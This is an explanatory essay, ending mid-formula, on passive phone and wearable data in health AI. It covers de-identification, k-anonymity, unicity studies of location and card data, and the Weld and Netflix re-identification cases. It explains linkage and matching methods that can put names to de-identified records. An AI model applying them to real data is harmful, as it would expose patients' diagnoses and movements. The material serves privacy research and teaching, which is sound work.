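# Passive Behavioural Data in Health AI: De-identification, Re-identification and Informed Consent

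## Passive data, health AI and what de-identification means

Passive data are records that a phone, a wearable or an online service makes without the person entering anything. A phone logs its position by GPS, its accelerometer registers movement, and its operating system records when the screen lights up and when calls start and stop. Watches and rings add heart rate and sleep. Some passive data are recorded outside the person's device. Mobile operators, for example, store which mast a handset used each time it contacted the network, partly for billing, and this gives them a rough record of where each customer has been. Passive data that arise as a by-product of a service people use for some other purpose are called data exhaust. Researchers call data that the patient has to type in, as in a mood diary or questionnaire, active data.

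Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's health or behaviour from passive data, usually with machine learning. In *Data mining for health*, Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues (2018) see its novelty in how it turns mundane information into health information. Few people think of their typing rhythm as medical until an algorithm uses it to measure mood. Mental illness has been the main target so far, because sensors don't depend on patients noticing their own symptoms. People with bipolar disorder, for example, swing between depression and mania (or hypomania, its milder form), and often don't recognise the upswings. Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, cite a finding that fewer than a quarter of patients recognised ever having had a manic or hypomanic episode, while over 80% recognised their past depressions.

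The studies are mostly small and short. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used only a phone's own sensors. The median study had 52 participants and ran for eight weeks. Depression was the most studied condition, with 16 or 18 studies, followed by bipolar disorder with 10 or 11 (the review's abstract and table give different counts). Schizophrenia, stress and anxiety came next, and a handful of studies covered alcohol use, Parkinson's disease and sleep apnoea. People with higher depression scores tend to visit fewer places. In bipolar patients, severe depression was associated with more screen time, fewer outgoing calls and less movement, and mania with the reverse. These patterns do not always hold across groups. Depressed teenagers in a South Korean study received more calls than their peers, whereas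 studies of adults had found fewer.

### From phone to trained model

Suppose a psychiatric clinic enrols 150 people with bipolar disorder and asks each to keep an app on their phone for a year, so that a model can learn to predict relapse. This example is hypothetical but close to real research. Dumas and colleagues list a year-long GPS study of 159 bipolar patients in Taiwan, and a 2026 systematic review, *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models in Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Bipolar Disorder*, found seventeen studies with relapse as the outcome, four of which looked at hospital admission.

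The app records location every five minutes, along with movement and every time the screen goes on or off. That makes 105,120 location fixes per patient in a year. Each phone uploads its data under a code, say P-0417, and the clinic keeps a separate file that ties codes to names. The clinic looks up the same 150 people in the hospital's records, extracts the date of every admission for mania or depression, replaces the names with the codes and joins the two files. Joining records about the same person is called linkage.

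A program next divides each patient's year into weeks and computes a few numbers for each week, called features in machine learning: the number of places the patient visited, the share of time spent at home, minutes of movement, and minutes of screen use between midnight and six. Each week also gets a label, 1 if an admission followed within four weeks and 0 if not. Training on some patients' weeks adjusts the model to bring its output closer to the labels, and the researchers then test it on other patients. The model can then estimate the probability of relapse from any new week of phone data.

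Halabi and colleagues built such a pipeline. They followed 178 bipolar outpatients for an average of 540 days with a ring that tracked activity and sleep, computed 252 features from the ring's data and daily self-ratings, and took their labels from a weekly questionnaire about manic symptoms. Given one symptomatic stretch and one stable stretch, the model using ring data alone ranked the symptomatic one higher about 91% of the time. But the features and the label came from the same seven days, so the model was detecting a present state. D'Alfonso, Coghlan and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Dimensions of Digital Phenotyping Within the Context of Mental Healthcare*, distinguish this from predicting a future state, which Halabi and colleagues explicitly say they have not shown. Evidence for prediction is more limited. The review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026) describes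 a schizophrenia study in which anomalies in mobility, communication and sleep preceded relapse by up to 72 hours.

Only 43 of the 178 ring-wearers had a symptomatic period that the analysis could use. The invented study would also have few positive examples. If thirty of its patients had one admission each, about 120 of its 7,800 patient-weeks would be labelled 1. This scarcity gives researchers a strong reason to pool files across clinics, keep them for years and pass them on, which raises the question of whether patients can be identified.

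### The words for taking names away

A direct identifier is a value that can be used on its own to name or contact a person, such as a name, a phone number or an email address. P-0417's file contains none, because the clinic replaced them with a code. This is called pseudonymisation, and whoever holds the key can undo it. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) observe in *Anonymization* that practitioners have often thought pseudonymisation was enough, assuming that a file without names cannot be traced back to anyone.

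Data that remain after de-identification may still identify someone. A quasi-identifier is a value that does not identify a person alone but can in combination with others, such as birth date, sex and postcode in a hospital extract, or a phone's usual overnight location in phone data. To use one, an attacker needs auxiliary information, which is anything they already know or can look up about the person, such as an electoral roll entry, geotagged posts, or a colleague's memory of where the person was on Tuesday. Re-identification means using this information to link a de-identified record to a specific person.

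De-identification means removing or altering identifiers so that records are harder to link to people. NIST, the US standards agency, treats it in its 2023 guidance as a collection of techniques whose effectiveness varies with the kind of data. Calling data de-identified therefore does not establish that people can no longer be identified from them. The aim is anonymous data, which the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, defines as "information which does not relate to an identified or identifiable natural person".

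In practice, these terms are used inconsistently. In California's privacy statute and others in the US, "de-identified" means roughly what "anonymous" means in the GDPR, while HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, has its own de-identification standards. Pseudonymisation also has a wide and a narrow sense. According to IHE's *De-Identification Handbook*, a guide for health-data systems, the European Data Protection Board now uses the term for changes to quasi-identifiers as well as names, which conflicts with NIST's usage. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that "the data were de-identified" unless they also know which values were changed and how.

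### k-anonymity, and where it stops working

Sweeney's *k-Anonymity* (2002) gives the classic protection for a table of quasi-identifiers. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values occurs at least k times, so that each person shares theirs with at least k − 1 others. Data holders usually achieve this by making values coarser. The six patients below, from the invented study, form a table with k = 2. The hospital holds exact birth dates and postcodes but releases only five-year bands and the first three postcode digits.

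| Code | Held: birth date, postcode | Released: birth years | Released: sex | Released: postcode | Released: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12 March 1981, 02138 | 1980–84 | F | 021** | Mania |
| P2 | 3 June 1984, 02141 | 1980–84 | F | 021** | None |
| P3 | 30 January 1972, 02139 | 1970–74 | M | 021** | Depression |
| P4 | 9 October 1973, 02142 | 1970–74 | M | 021** | None |
| P5 | 21 July 1990, 02446 | 1990–94 | F | 024** | Mania |
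| P6 | 2 February 1993, 02445 | 1990–94 | F | 024** | Mania |

An acquaintance who knows P1's birth date and postcode, and that she took part, finds two matching rows and has an even chance of picking hers. In a larger group of k rows, the chance falls to 1/k. The grouping protects P5 and P6 less because both had an admission for mania, so an acquaintance of either learns about the mania without working out which row is hers. Sweeney's illustration contains a similar pair, two women who share every quasi-identifier and a diagnosis of hypertension.

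The method assumes, as Sweeney states, that the data holder can tell which attributes also appear in outside sources. That is reasonable for birth dates and postcodes but unrealistic for a location trace. A neighbour knows where the patient spends evenings, an employer knows where they spend weekdays, and a cousin knows where they spent one weekend in Lisbon. Someone might know any of the 105,120 fixes, so all of them have to count as quasi-identifiers.

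Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out what happens as quasi-identifiers multiply. Take N people and d attributes, and coarsen every attribute so brutally that each released value covers half the population. A given combination of values then fits N × (1/2)^d people on average. What matters is whether a person who occupies a combination has company there. Writing x for (1/2)^d, the probability that an occupied combination holds at least two people is

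P = 1 − N·x·(1 − x)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − x)^N).

Aggarwal puts the population of the earth at six billion. With that value for N, P is about 98% at thirty attributes, 31% at thirty-three and 8% at thirty-five. For the clinic's 150 patients, eight attributes are enough to bring the average below one person per combination.

This calculation treats the attributes as independent, but locations are not. Someone at home at 02:00 is almost certainly still there at 02:05, so the data contain far fewer separate facts than location fixes. Even so, a year of anyone's location data very likely contains at least eight separate facts.

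Studies of real traces support the same conclusion. In *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019) survey attempts to make whole traces k-anonymous. They report that most points in a trace are easy to hide among other people's, because people sleep, commute and shop in the same districts, but a few are not, and k-anonymity requires hiding every point. If one patient spent a weekend in Lisbon and the most similar other patient stayed in town, the released location for those two days must be a region that covers both places. In one phone-network study in the survey, protecting against an attacker who knew a person's three most visited places meant publishing nothing finer than movements between US states, even at k = 2. A relapse model that relies on how long a patient stayed at home could not use such data.

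A better algorithm in the same survey, which coarsens each point separately and only as much as necessary, reached k = 2 with a typical resolution of one kilometre and one hour. It was tested on two weeks of data from tens of thousands of phone subscribers or more, and it works better on larger databases. A clinic with 150 patients and a full year of data has far fewer people and a much longer record for each, and both make k = 2 harder to reach at that resolution. Releasing the weekly features instead of the coordinates does not help much either, because ten features over fifty-two weeks are 520 numbers per patient, and Aggarwal's arithmetic applies to those too.

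### Unique, named, inferred

Research on re-identification measures whether a record is unique, whether someone can link it to a name, and whether an outsider can learn something about a person even without finding their record. A record can be unique without anyone linking it to a name, but people often quote a result about one of these outcomes as a result about another.

Suppose a colleague of Anna, one of the patients, remembers where she was at three particular times last spring. If exactly one trace in the file passes through all three points, that trace is unique given those points. The share of traces that are unique in this way is called unicity. Researchers can measure it without attacking anybody, by drawing the known points at random from the traces themselves. This method assumes that the attacker's knowledge matches the file perfectly, which Fiore and colleagues call a best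 case for the attacker and unlikely in practice.

To identify the record as Anna's, the colleague also needs memories accurate enough to match what the phone logged and grounds for thinking that Anna is in the file. Otherwise, as Gadotti and colleagues point out, the one matching trace may belong to a stranger who happened to be in the same places. If the match is right, she learns everything else in the row, including the admissions. Removing the medical columns would not fully prevent this, because regular visits to a psychiatric clinic are visible in the trace itself.

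Someone can learn a new fact about a person without taking either step. P5 and P6 showed one way this can happen. Another is membership inference, which means working out from a dataset or a trained model whether a given person's data went into it. Every participant in the invented study has bipolar disorder, so anyone who learns that Anna took part also learns her diagnosis, even if nobody ever finds her trace. NIST calls the general problem inference risk and says in its guidance that this risk cannot reach zero while the data contain any information.

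Some inferences about Anna do not count against the de-identification. NIST distinguishes inferences that can be made about a person because their records are in the data from those that a statistical model of the population would support about anyone. If the relapse model shows that several nights of late screen use tend to precede an admission, anyone who can see Anna's screen use can apply that finding to her, whether or not she joined the study. De-identifying the training data does not prevent this.

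## Measuring how unique a person's trace is

The largest datasets in re-identification research come from studies of unicity. Suppose that a dataset holds N traces, one per person. Each trace is a set of points, and a point is a place together with a time. To estimate unicity for p known points, a researcher picks a person, draws p points at random from that person's trace, and counts how many traces in the whole dataset contain all of them. Call this count m. It is at least 1, because the person's own trace always fits. If it is exactly 1, the person is unique given those points. The researcher repeats the draw for n people and takes the share who turned out to be unique:

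ε_p = (number of people with m = 1) / n.

Take three invented phone users whose phones each contacted one mast at three times on a Monday.

| Person | 08:00 | 13:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | North | Centre | Park |
| Ben | North | Centre | Harbour |
| Carla | North | South | Park |

Anna shares each of her points with someone else, so no single point identifies her, but two together can. Ben shares her North and Centre points, and Carla shares her North and Park points, but only Anna was at both Centre at 13:00 and Park at 18:00. One of her three possible pairs is therefore unique, while Ben and Carla each have two unique pairs out of three. Averaging these proportions gives a unicity of 5/9, or 56%, for two points. Unicity is 22% for one point and 100% for three.

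The calculation uses two group sizes. The number of people tested, n, affects only the precision of the estimate. The number of people they are compared with, N, affects the result itself, because each extra person is another chance of a match. Most of the argument about unicity concerns N. In *There goes Wally*, Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018) compared each of 30,000 people with the traces of more than 30 million subscribers. With 30,000 people tested, a result of 95% has a standard error of just over 0.1 percentage points.

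### Phone masts and credit cards

In the best-known measurement, *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) analysed fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records located each person by hour and nearest mast. Four of these time-and-place points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

In 2015 de Montjoye and a different group of co-authors applied the measure to three months of credit-card records from 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops in an unnamed OECD country. El Emam (2015) summarised and criticised their study in *Is it safe to anonymize data?*. Knowing the shop and date of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people. Women were unique slightly more often than men (93% against 89%), and people on high incomes more often than people on low ones.

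Card payments and phone-mast records differ technically, but in both cases each person uses only a handful of the thousands of shops or masts in a country, and the days and hours of use multiply the possible combinations. Other passive data share this structure, so the high unicity of phone and card data is likely to extend to them.

### Home and work

An attacker is more likely to know where someone lives and works than to know randomly drawn points from their trace. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge counted how many people in the United States share the same pair of home and work areas. They called this group the anonymity set. If its size is 1, nobody else lives and works in the same two areas.

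Their data came from the US Census Bureau and covered 103 million workers in 42 states, at three geographic scales. A census block is often a single city block, and a census tract is comparable to a ZIP code.

| Area known for home and work | Median anonymity set | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 446 | 92 |

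When home and work locations are recorded by census block, most workers have a home-work pair that no one else shares. By census tract, the typical worker shares the pair with twenty others, but 24.2% of workers are in a group of five or fewer. Knowing only a person's home tract leaves an average of 1,592 candidates, while also knowing the work tract typically leaves 21. Workers who live and work in different tracts are the most exposed, and they made up 94.1% of the workers.

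These counts have an advantage over the phone and card studies because the records cover about 96% of private-sector jobs in the included states, so few people outside the data could share a home-workplace pair with someone inside it. Their weakness is that they are counts of artificial workers, which the Census Bureau releases instead of the raw records and generates to preserve the joint distribution of homes and workplaces. Golle and Partridge got nearly identical results from three separately generated versions. That rules out a fluke in one version, but it doesn't show how closely the artificial workers resemble real ones at the level of a single block.

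Zang and Bolot did a similar analysis of call records from across the United States, assuming an attacker would know each customer's most visited masts. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, they found that an attacker who knew the top two masts, probably those near home and work, could single out up to 35% of users.

That share depends on how much people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four random points singled out nearly 75% of the population studied in Shenzhen, and that adding more points raised this only to a ceiling near 80%. Only 37% of mobile users there made calls frequently, compared with 80% in the American data. If infrequent callers are counted as being at no risk, the top two locations single out half as large a share of users in Shenzhen as in the American data. Many people in Shenzhen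 may also have split their calls between two numbers. An app that logs a GPS fix every five minutes, like the one in the invented bipolar study, does not have the gaps that infrequent or split calling leaves in a trace.

### Coarser places and longer time steps

A data holder who finds that traces are unique can blur them, replacing the mast with a district or the minute with the hour. De Montjoye and colleagues did this to their phone data and fitted a formula in which uniqueness falls slowly, approximately as the one-tenth power of the resolution. It takes about a thousandfold loss of detail to double the power term in that formula. They concluded that even coarse datasets provide little anonymity.

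Pyrgelis and colleagues measured the effect in a much larger group of people, using data from one working day on a national phone network. The network had logged every data request and every move between areas, as well as calls and texts, which made up only about 1% of the events. The average subscriber generated 279 events at 15 different places that day. The researchers varied the time step and the size of the map's grid squares.

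| Time step | Grid square | Known points | Traces singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2 km | 4 | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 1 km | 4 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 1 km | 4 | 63% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2 km | 4 | 35% |
| 15 minutes | 1 km | 10 | 97% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2 km | 10 | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 25 km | 10 | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 125 km | 10 | 25% |
| 60 minutes | 125 km | 10 | 1% |

Coarsening the time resolution from five minutes to an hour cuts unicity at four points from 95% to 35%, a far sharper fall than a one-tenth power suggests. The length of the record probably explains much of the difference. Four points drawn from fifteen months will usually fall on different days in different weeks, while four drawn from one working day will often catch the same home and the same desk, where many neighbours and colleagues will have been within the same hour. The larger number of people also matters.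 The tenth-power formula therefore describes the dataset that de Montjoye and colleagues fitted it to, and a data holder with a shorter record shouldn't assume that it applies to their data.

The rows for ten points show that coarsening the data mostly raises the number of points an attacker needs, so it gives limited protection. The same was true of the credit-card records. With shops merged into groups of 350, dates into blocks of fifteen days and prices into wide bands, four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. In the phone data, unicity collapsed only when both dimensions became very coarse together, so that the data placed a person somewhere within 125 kilometres during a given hour.

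Coarsening also protects some people more than others. Pyrgelis and colleagues divided time into 15-minute steps and space into 1-kilometre squares, then compared traces that three points always singled out with traces that three points almost never singled out. People in the first group had visited 16.7 places in the day on average, and those in the second 5.5. Points in quiet locations were more identifying than points in busy ones, and points from working hours were more identifying than points from the small hours of the night. If bipolar patients do move more during mania and less during depression, their traces would be easier to single out during mania.

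### Does a bigger crowd hide people?

The phone and card studies each covered only part of a country's population. El Emam, a health-data researcher at the University of Ottawa, objected that this inflates the results. In his example, a shopper called Sally is the only person in the dataset who visited a shoe shop one day and a grocery the next. A customer of another bank might have done the same, in which case Sally would be unique in the sample but not in the country.

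The principle is sound, and El Emam later estimated its effect in a piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He assumed that the unnamed country had about 22 million adults who could hold credit cards, which would make the 1.1 million people in the data a 5% sample. He simulated such a population and found that 90% of the sample could look unique even if fewer than 1% of the population were unique. He called less than 1% "a much more likely conclusion" than 90%.

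A footnote explains how the simulated population worked. Everyone in it was either unique or had exactly one double with an identical series of purchases. Let a be the share of the population that is truly unique and f the share of the population that ends up in the sample. A unique person always looks unique in the sample. Someone with a double looks unique whenever the double is left out, which happens with probability 1 − f. The share that looks unique is therefore

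s = a + (1 − a)(1 − f).

With f = 0.05, s would be 95% even if nobody were unique, which is more than the 90% observed. El Emam's estimate is therefore the lowest value the observation allows, and the calculation gives no reason to think the truth is near it. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed number of card users in the country. In *Is it safe to anonymize data?* he assumed 5.5 million, which makes the sample 20% of the population. The formula then becomes 0.90 = a + (1 − a)(0.8), which gives a = 50%.

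Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, had three months of call records for a million people, by mast and hour, so they could check the method by comparing an estimate from a sample with the true value for the full million. In a sample of 200,000 people, two known points singled out 86%. With El Emam's formula, 0.86 = a + (1 − a)(0.8), which gives a = 0.30 for the full million, but the measured value was 0.69.

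They also proved that the method always returns the lowest possible estimate. In a 20% sample, a person with one double looks unique 80% of the time. A person with two doubles looks unique only when both are missing, which happens 64% of the time, and for someone in a group of ten the figure is about 13%. People in pairs are therefore more likely to be mistaken for uniques than people in larger groups. As a result, a population made up only of uniques and pairs can produce a given sample score with fewer true uniques than a real population, which contains groups of many sizes.

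El Emam was right, though, that unicity falls as the population grows. With two points, it fell from 86% among 200,000 people to 69% among a million. With three points, it fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. With four points, it was still 98% among a million. Unicity across a whole country depends on how the curve continues, and Farzanehfar and colleagues extended it in two ways.

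One was a simulation that gave each artificial person ten neighbouring masts, a number of records drawn from the activity levels in the real data, and times drawn from the weekly rhythm of phone use. It assigned each record to one of the ten masts, with the person's favourites far more likely to be chosen than the rest. The simulation reproduced the measured curves up to a million people. It gave a unicity of 93% with four points for 60 million people, and the paper reports 99% for 20 million. Both estimates are far above 1%, but they do not fit together well. The researchers' own proof, described below, shows that the curve must flatten as it falls, so if unicity has dropped one percentage point by 20 million people, it cannot drop another six by 60 million.

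The other route was a proof about the shape of the curve. Suppose that a randomly chosen stranger's trace has probability q of containing the points an attacker knows about Anna. Anna is unique among N people if all N − 1 others fail to match, which has probability (1 − q)^(N−1). Unicity is the average of this quantity over everyone in Anna's position:

ε_p(N) = average of (1 − q)^(N−1).

Each term falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly as N grows. Such a curve is convex, and an average of convex curves is also convex. A convex curve never drops below its tangent, so a straight line that follows the curve's slope at a million people gives a lower bound for larger populations. Farzanehfar and colleagues took the slope from the measurements between 900,000 and a million. With four points, the line starts at 98% and falls by about 1.3 percentage points per additional million people,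 to 73% at 20 million and 22% at 60 million. With five points, it is still at 87% at 60 million.

Only the shape of the curve has been proved, so the 22% is not a proved minimum, though people tend to quote it as one. The slope was measured over a gap of 100,000 people and then extrapolated across 59 million, which multiplies any error by 590. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the difference between the two measurements would change the 22% by about six percentage points.

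The proof also requires two assumptions. First, all traces must come from one underlying distribution, so that adding people means adding more of the same kind of people in the same places. Second, traces must be independent of one another, which isn't true of couples who live and travel together or patients on the same ward. Farzanehfar and colleagues make claims only about the average, which such ties hardly affect in a dataset of millions but might affect in a file from a single clinic.

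To test how much their simulation depended on one country's habits, the three researchers varied the activity levels and the preference for favourite places, and ran 63 versions, each with 20 million people. Unicity with four points averaged 88%, and the lowest value was 43%. With two points the average was 31% and the lowest value 7%, so at this scale unicity depends heavily on how many points the attacker knows. Shuffling each person's times and places, so that the right places appeared at the wrong hours, hardly changed the results. Unicity seems to come more from the large number of possible combinations than from anyone's particular routine.

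Pyrgelis and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they studied a real population of more than 30 million people. At hourly resolution, they found that 35% of people were unique with four points and 81% with ten. The four-point figure is far above 1% but far below what the simulation gives for 20 or 60 million people. The two results don't contradict each other, since the real data covered one day and the simulation imitates three months, but the 93% is still an extrapolation. The three-month data are the closer comparison for a year-long health study.

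The wider population matters only if the attacker doesn't know whether the person is in the file. If a colleague doesn't know whether Anna joined the study, the chance that a matching record belongs to a stranger depends on how many people outside the file would also fit it. With 150 patients drawn from a large city, that could be many. But if Anna mentioned the study to the colleague, the colleague only needs her record to be unique among the 150. El Emam described his threat model as the most likely one. That may be true for bank customers, but patients talk to their families, and a clinic's staff know who enrolled.

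Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) raised a related objection in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*. They regard unicity as a new name for uniqueness, and they doubt that an attacker could easily collect the dates, shops and prices of someone's small purchases. They asked for the card data, but de Montjoye and his co-authors declined for contractual and privacy reasons, so they used nearly four million discharge records from California's hospitals in 2009. These records cover every patient, which avoids the sampling problem, and a neighbour might know the nine columns they treat as quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex, ZIP code and hospital. But this choice also avoids the main difficulty with location traces, which is that any point may be a quasi-identifier.

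Their complaint about access applies widely. Farzanehfar and colleagues shared their code and offered their simulation inputs on request, but not the raw records. The phone company behind the 30-million-person study would not let Pyrgelis and colleagues publish even the exact number of subscribers. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. El Emam declared a financial interest in a company that develops anonymisation software, and de Montjoye co-wrote both the card study and the paper defending its conclusions.

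### Estimating from an incomplete sample

El Emam's simulation assumed a structure for the missing part of the population. In 2019 Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye instead estimated it from the visible part, for tables of personal attributes. They used a copula, a statistical model that describes how common each value is and, separately, how the attributes are related. When fitted to a dataset that omits most of the population, the model can estimate how many people in the full population are likely to share, say, a birth date, a postcode and a marital status. This gives a probability for each individual that a match on those attributes would be the right person.

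The researchers tested the method on 210 populations. It scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at telling unique people from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They used it to estimate that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset with fifteen demographic attributes.

This answers the sampling objection directly, because it estimates uniqueness in the population rather than in the sample. But the method is for demographic tables, and a trace of a hundred thousand location fixes has far too many dimensions to treat each one as a column in such a model. In 2025 the same three researchers published a more general scaling law, a two-parameter formula that uses a small experiment to forecast what share of people an identification technique would correctly identify in a much larger population. El Emam had disagreed with Farzanehfar's team about this kind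 of extrapolation.

### From a unique trace to a person

All the random-point measurements above assume that the known points are error-free, because the researchers drew them from the same records they then searched. Pyrgelis and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not account for sightings missing from the phone company's logs. A coworker may have seen Anna in a café while her phone was producing no records, or while it was connected to a mast across the river.

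Under the strict rule, one wrong point is enough to lose the right trace, because either no trace or the wrong one will contain all four points. An attacker therefore has to accept near misses, which lets more strangers' traces match too. Pyrgelis and colleagues give some idea of how much this reduces uniqueness, although they compared whole days instead of a few points. Their strict rule required two traces to agree exactly. Their lenient rule let two traces match if, in every time slot, they shared a place or one of the phones was silent. At five minutes and 0.2 kilometres, 70% of the traces stayed unique under the lenient rule, against at least 90% under the strict one. At an hour and one kilometre, the lenient figure fell to 30%, while the strict one stayed above 90%. Tolerating errors therefore makes identification only a little harder with fine data but much harder with coarse data.

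Random draws also misrepresent what people know about each other. Most points in a trace are at home or at work, so a random draw tends to pick places where many other people are also present. Someone who remembers Anna's weekend in Lisbon knows a single point that does more to identify her than several of those. A colleague who has only ever seen her at the office could list fifty points and still not distinguish her from the person at the next desk. Unicity can therefore understate or overstate the risk from a particular attacker.

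Knowledge of someone's habits can also go out of date, unlike a sighting on a known date. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* analyses a year of app use by 3.5 million people in 33 countries, representing each person by the set of apps they used each month. These sets changed steadily as people tried new apps and dropped old ones, so a list of Anna's apps from January will match her record less well in December.

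De Montjoye and his co-authors wrote of re-identifying 90% of the card users, but the unique traces had no names on them, and El Emam pointed out that the researchers had identified nobody. Farzanehfar and colleagues also conflate uniqueness with re-identification when they compare their 22% with the 5% re-identification risk that a United Nations centre for humanitarian data accepts. The two percentages measure different things, because the risk to a person also depends on whether anyone holds four correct points about that person and tries to use them. El Emam also noted that re-identification doesn't strictly require uniqueness, since an attacker can guess between two matching traces. How often a match leads to the right name depends on how accurate and complete the attacker's source of names is.

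## Experiments that put names to de-identified records

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. The state's Group Insurance Commission had already deleted the names from state employees' hospital records and released the rest to researchers. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how to link such files. Both contain ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files can look for a voter and a patient who match on all three.

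Sweeney looked for the records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 and spent a night in hospital. In a much-repeated account, the law professor Paul Ohm wrote that six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Ohm's counts must come from the voter list, because he wrote that Cambridge had 54,000 residents when it had about 99,000. Sweeney sent the governor his own records, including diagnoses and prescriptions.

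Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that the voter list Sweeney used to identify Weld's hospital record left out about 45,000 residents. If one of them was a man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code, the record could have belonged to that man instead. The 2000 census counted 174 fifty-year-old men in that ZIP code. The probability that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%, and it rises to 66% if there were only 150 such men in 1996. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list gave Sweeney at best a two-in-three chance of being right.

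That figure is too low. The voter list had already ruled out the registered men, so only an unregistered man could have been Weld's double. Barth-Jones himself estimates that about 35% of adults in Cambridge were not on the list, which would be 61 of the 174. The probability that none of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^61, or 85%. Even if one did, the hospital record was as likely to be Weld's as the other man's, which brings the chance of a correct match to about 92%. (This assumes that fifty-year-old men registered at the same rate as other adults.)

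Barth-Jones argues more convincingly that Sweeney didn't need the voter list. Newspapers had reported the hospital, the date and the diagnosis of influenza, so anyone could have checked the record against the news. He concludes that Weld was an atypical target, and it is true that few patients collapse in front of television cameras. But it also means that knowing about one event on one date was enough to find a man's medical record, and a location trace contains many dated events.

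### How many people share a birth date, sex and ZIP code

Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate how many Americans a match on ZIP code, birth date and sex could single out. The census tables gave the number of residents of each ZIP code in eight age bands, but not their birth dates. She therefore compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. Ages 19 to 24, for example, cover six years, so there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. She counted everyone of those ages in a ZIP code as likely to be unique if there were at most 4,380 of them, and no one if there were more. Her total was 216 million of 248 million people, the widely quoted 87%.

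The problem with this rule is that 4,380 people will not each have a different combination. If birthdays fall at random, the share who have a combination to themselves is (1 − 1/4,380)^4,379, or about 37%, but the rule counts 100%. In a band with half as many people, the share is about 61%. The rule undercounts in bands just over the limit, where it counts nobody even though more than a third of people would still be unique. But most Americans lived in bands below the limit, so on balance the rule overcounts.

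Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, had better tables to work with. The 2000 census gave the number of men and women of each single year of age in every ZIP code, so he only had to assume that birthdays are spread evenly over the year. If n people share a ZIP code, sex and birth year, the expected proportion with a birthday of their own is

(364/365)^(n−1).

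This is the same expression as in the proof about unicity, with q = 1/365. Golle added up the groups and found that 63% of Americans were unique in 2000 and 61% in 1990. He could not explain the gap between his 61% and Sweeney's 87% because he lacked the details of her method, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of it. For counties instead of ZIP codes, the two studies nearly agree, at 15% and 18%.

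Exposure varies a lot around the national average. Barth-Jones notes that Weld's ZIP code, which is near Harvard and MIT, had about a thousand twenty-year-old men, and only 6% of them would have had a birthday that none of the others shared. Golle found that exposure rises rapidly after the age of fifty, as the number of people born in the same year shrinks. He suggests taking much greater care with the medical data of elderly people.

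Using a less precise birth date changes the result far more than choosing between the two estimates does. Golle's figure falls from 63% to 4.2% with only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2% with only the year. HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, a fixed list of values that data holders must remove or coarsen, now permits only the year of birth and usually only three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under this rule Weld would have shared his values with 7,299 other people.

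The US health department sponsored a test of the Safe Harbor standard in 2011. A team of statisticians took about 15,000 hospital records of Hispanic patients, de-identified under the standard, and tried to match them to named people in a commercial database. The hospital system then checked the proposed matches against the patients' real identities and found that two were correct, or 0.013% of the patients.

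Barth-Jones regards this as a realistic measure of the risk, and it is good evidence about coarse demographic data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* similarly objects that the cases people usually cite against de-identification, including Weld's, all involved poorly de-identified data. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Sweeney's answer that the matching values "[do] not have to be demographics". Any combination of values works if it is unique and appears in both the de-identified file and a file with names.

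### Matching on films

The best-known demonstration of Sweeney's point used data from Netflix, then a DVD rental company. In October 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm. Each record listed one subscriber's films, ratings and dates, without a name. Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because the file was a small sample and the company had altered some of the data.

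An outsider might know about any of a subscriber's film ratings, just as they might know about any point in a location trace, although ratings are not passive data because subscribers enter them. The attack did not use age or sex.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed an attacker who knows a few of a subscriber's films and roughly when she rated them. Sweeney's method needed exact agreement on every value, so one mistake would have lost the match. Narayanan and Shmatikov instead gave every record in the file a score, adding up over the films the attacker knows:

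score = sum of w × (closeness of rating + closeness of date), where w = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film).

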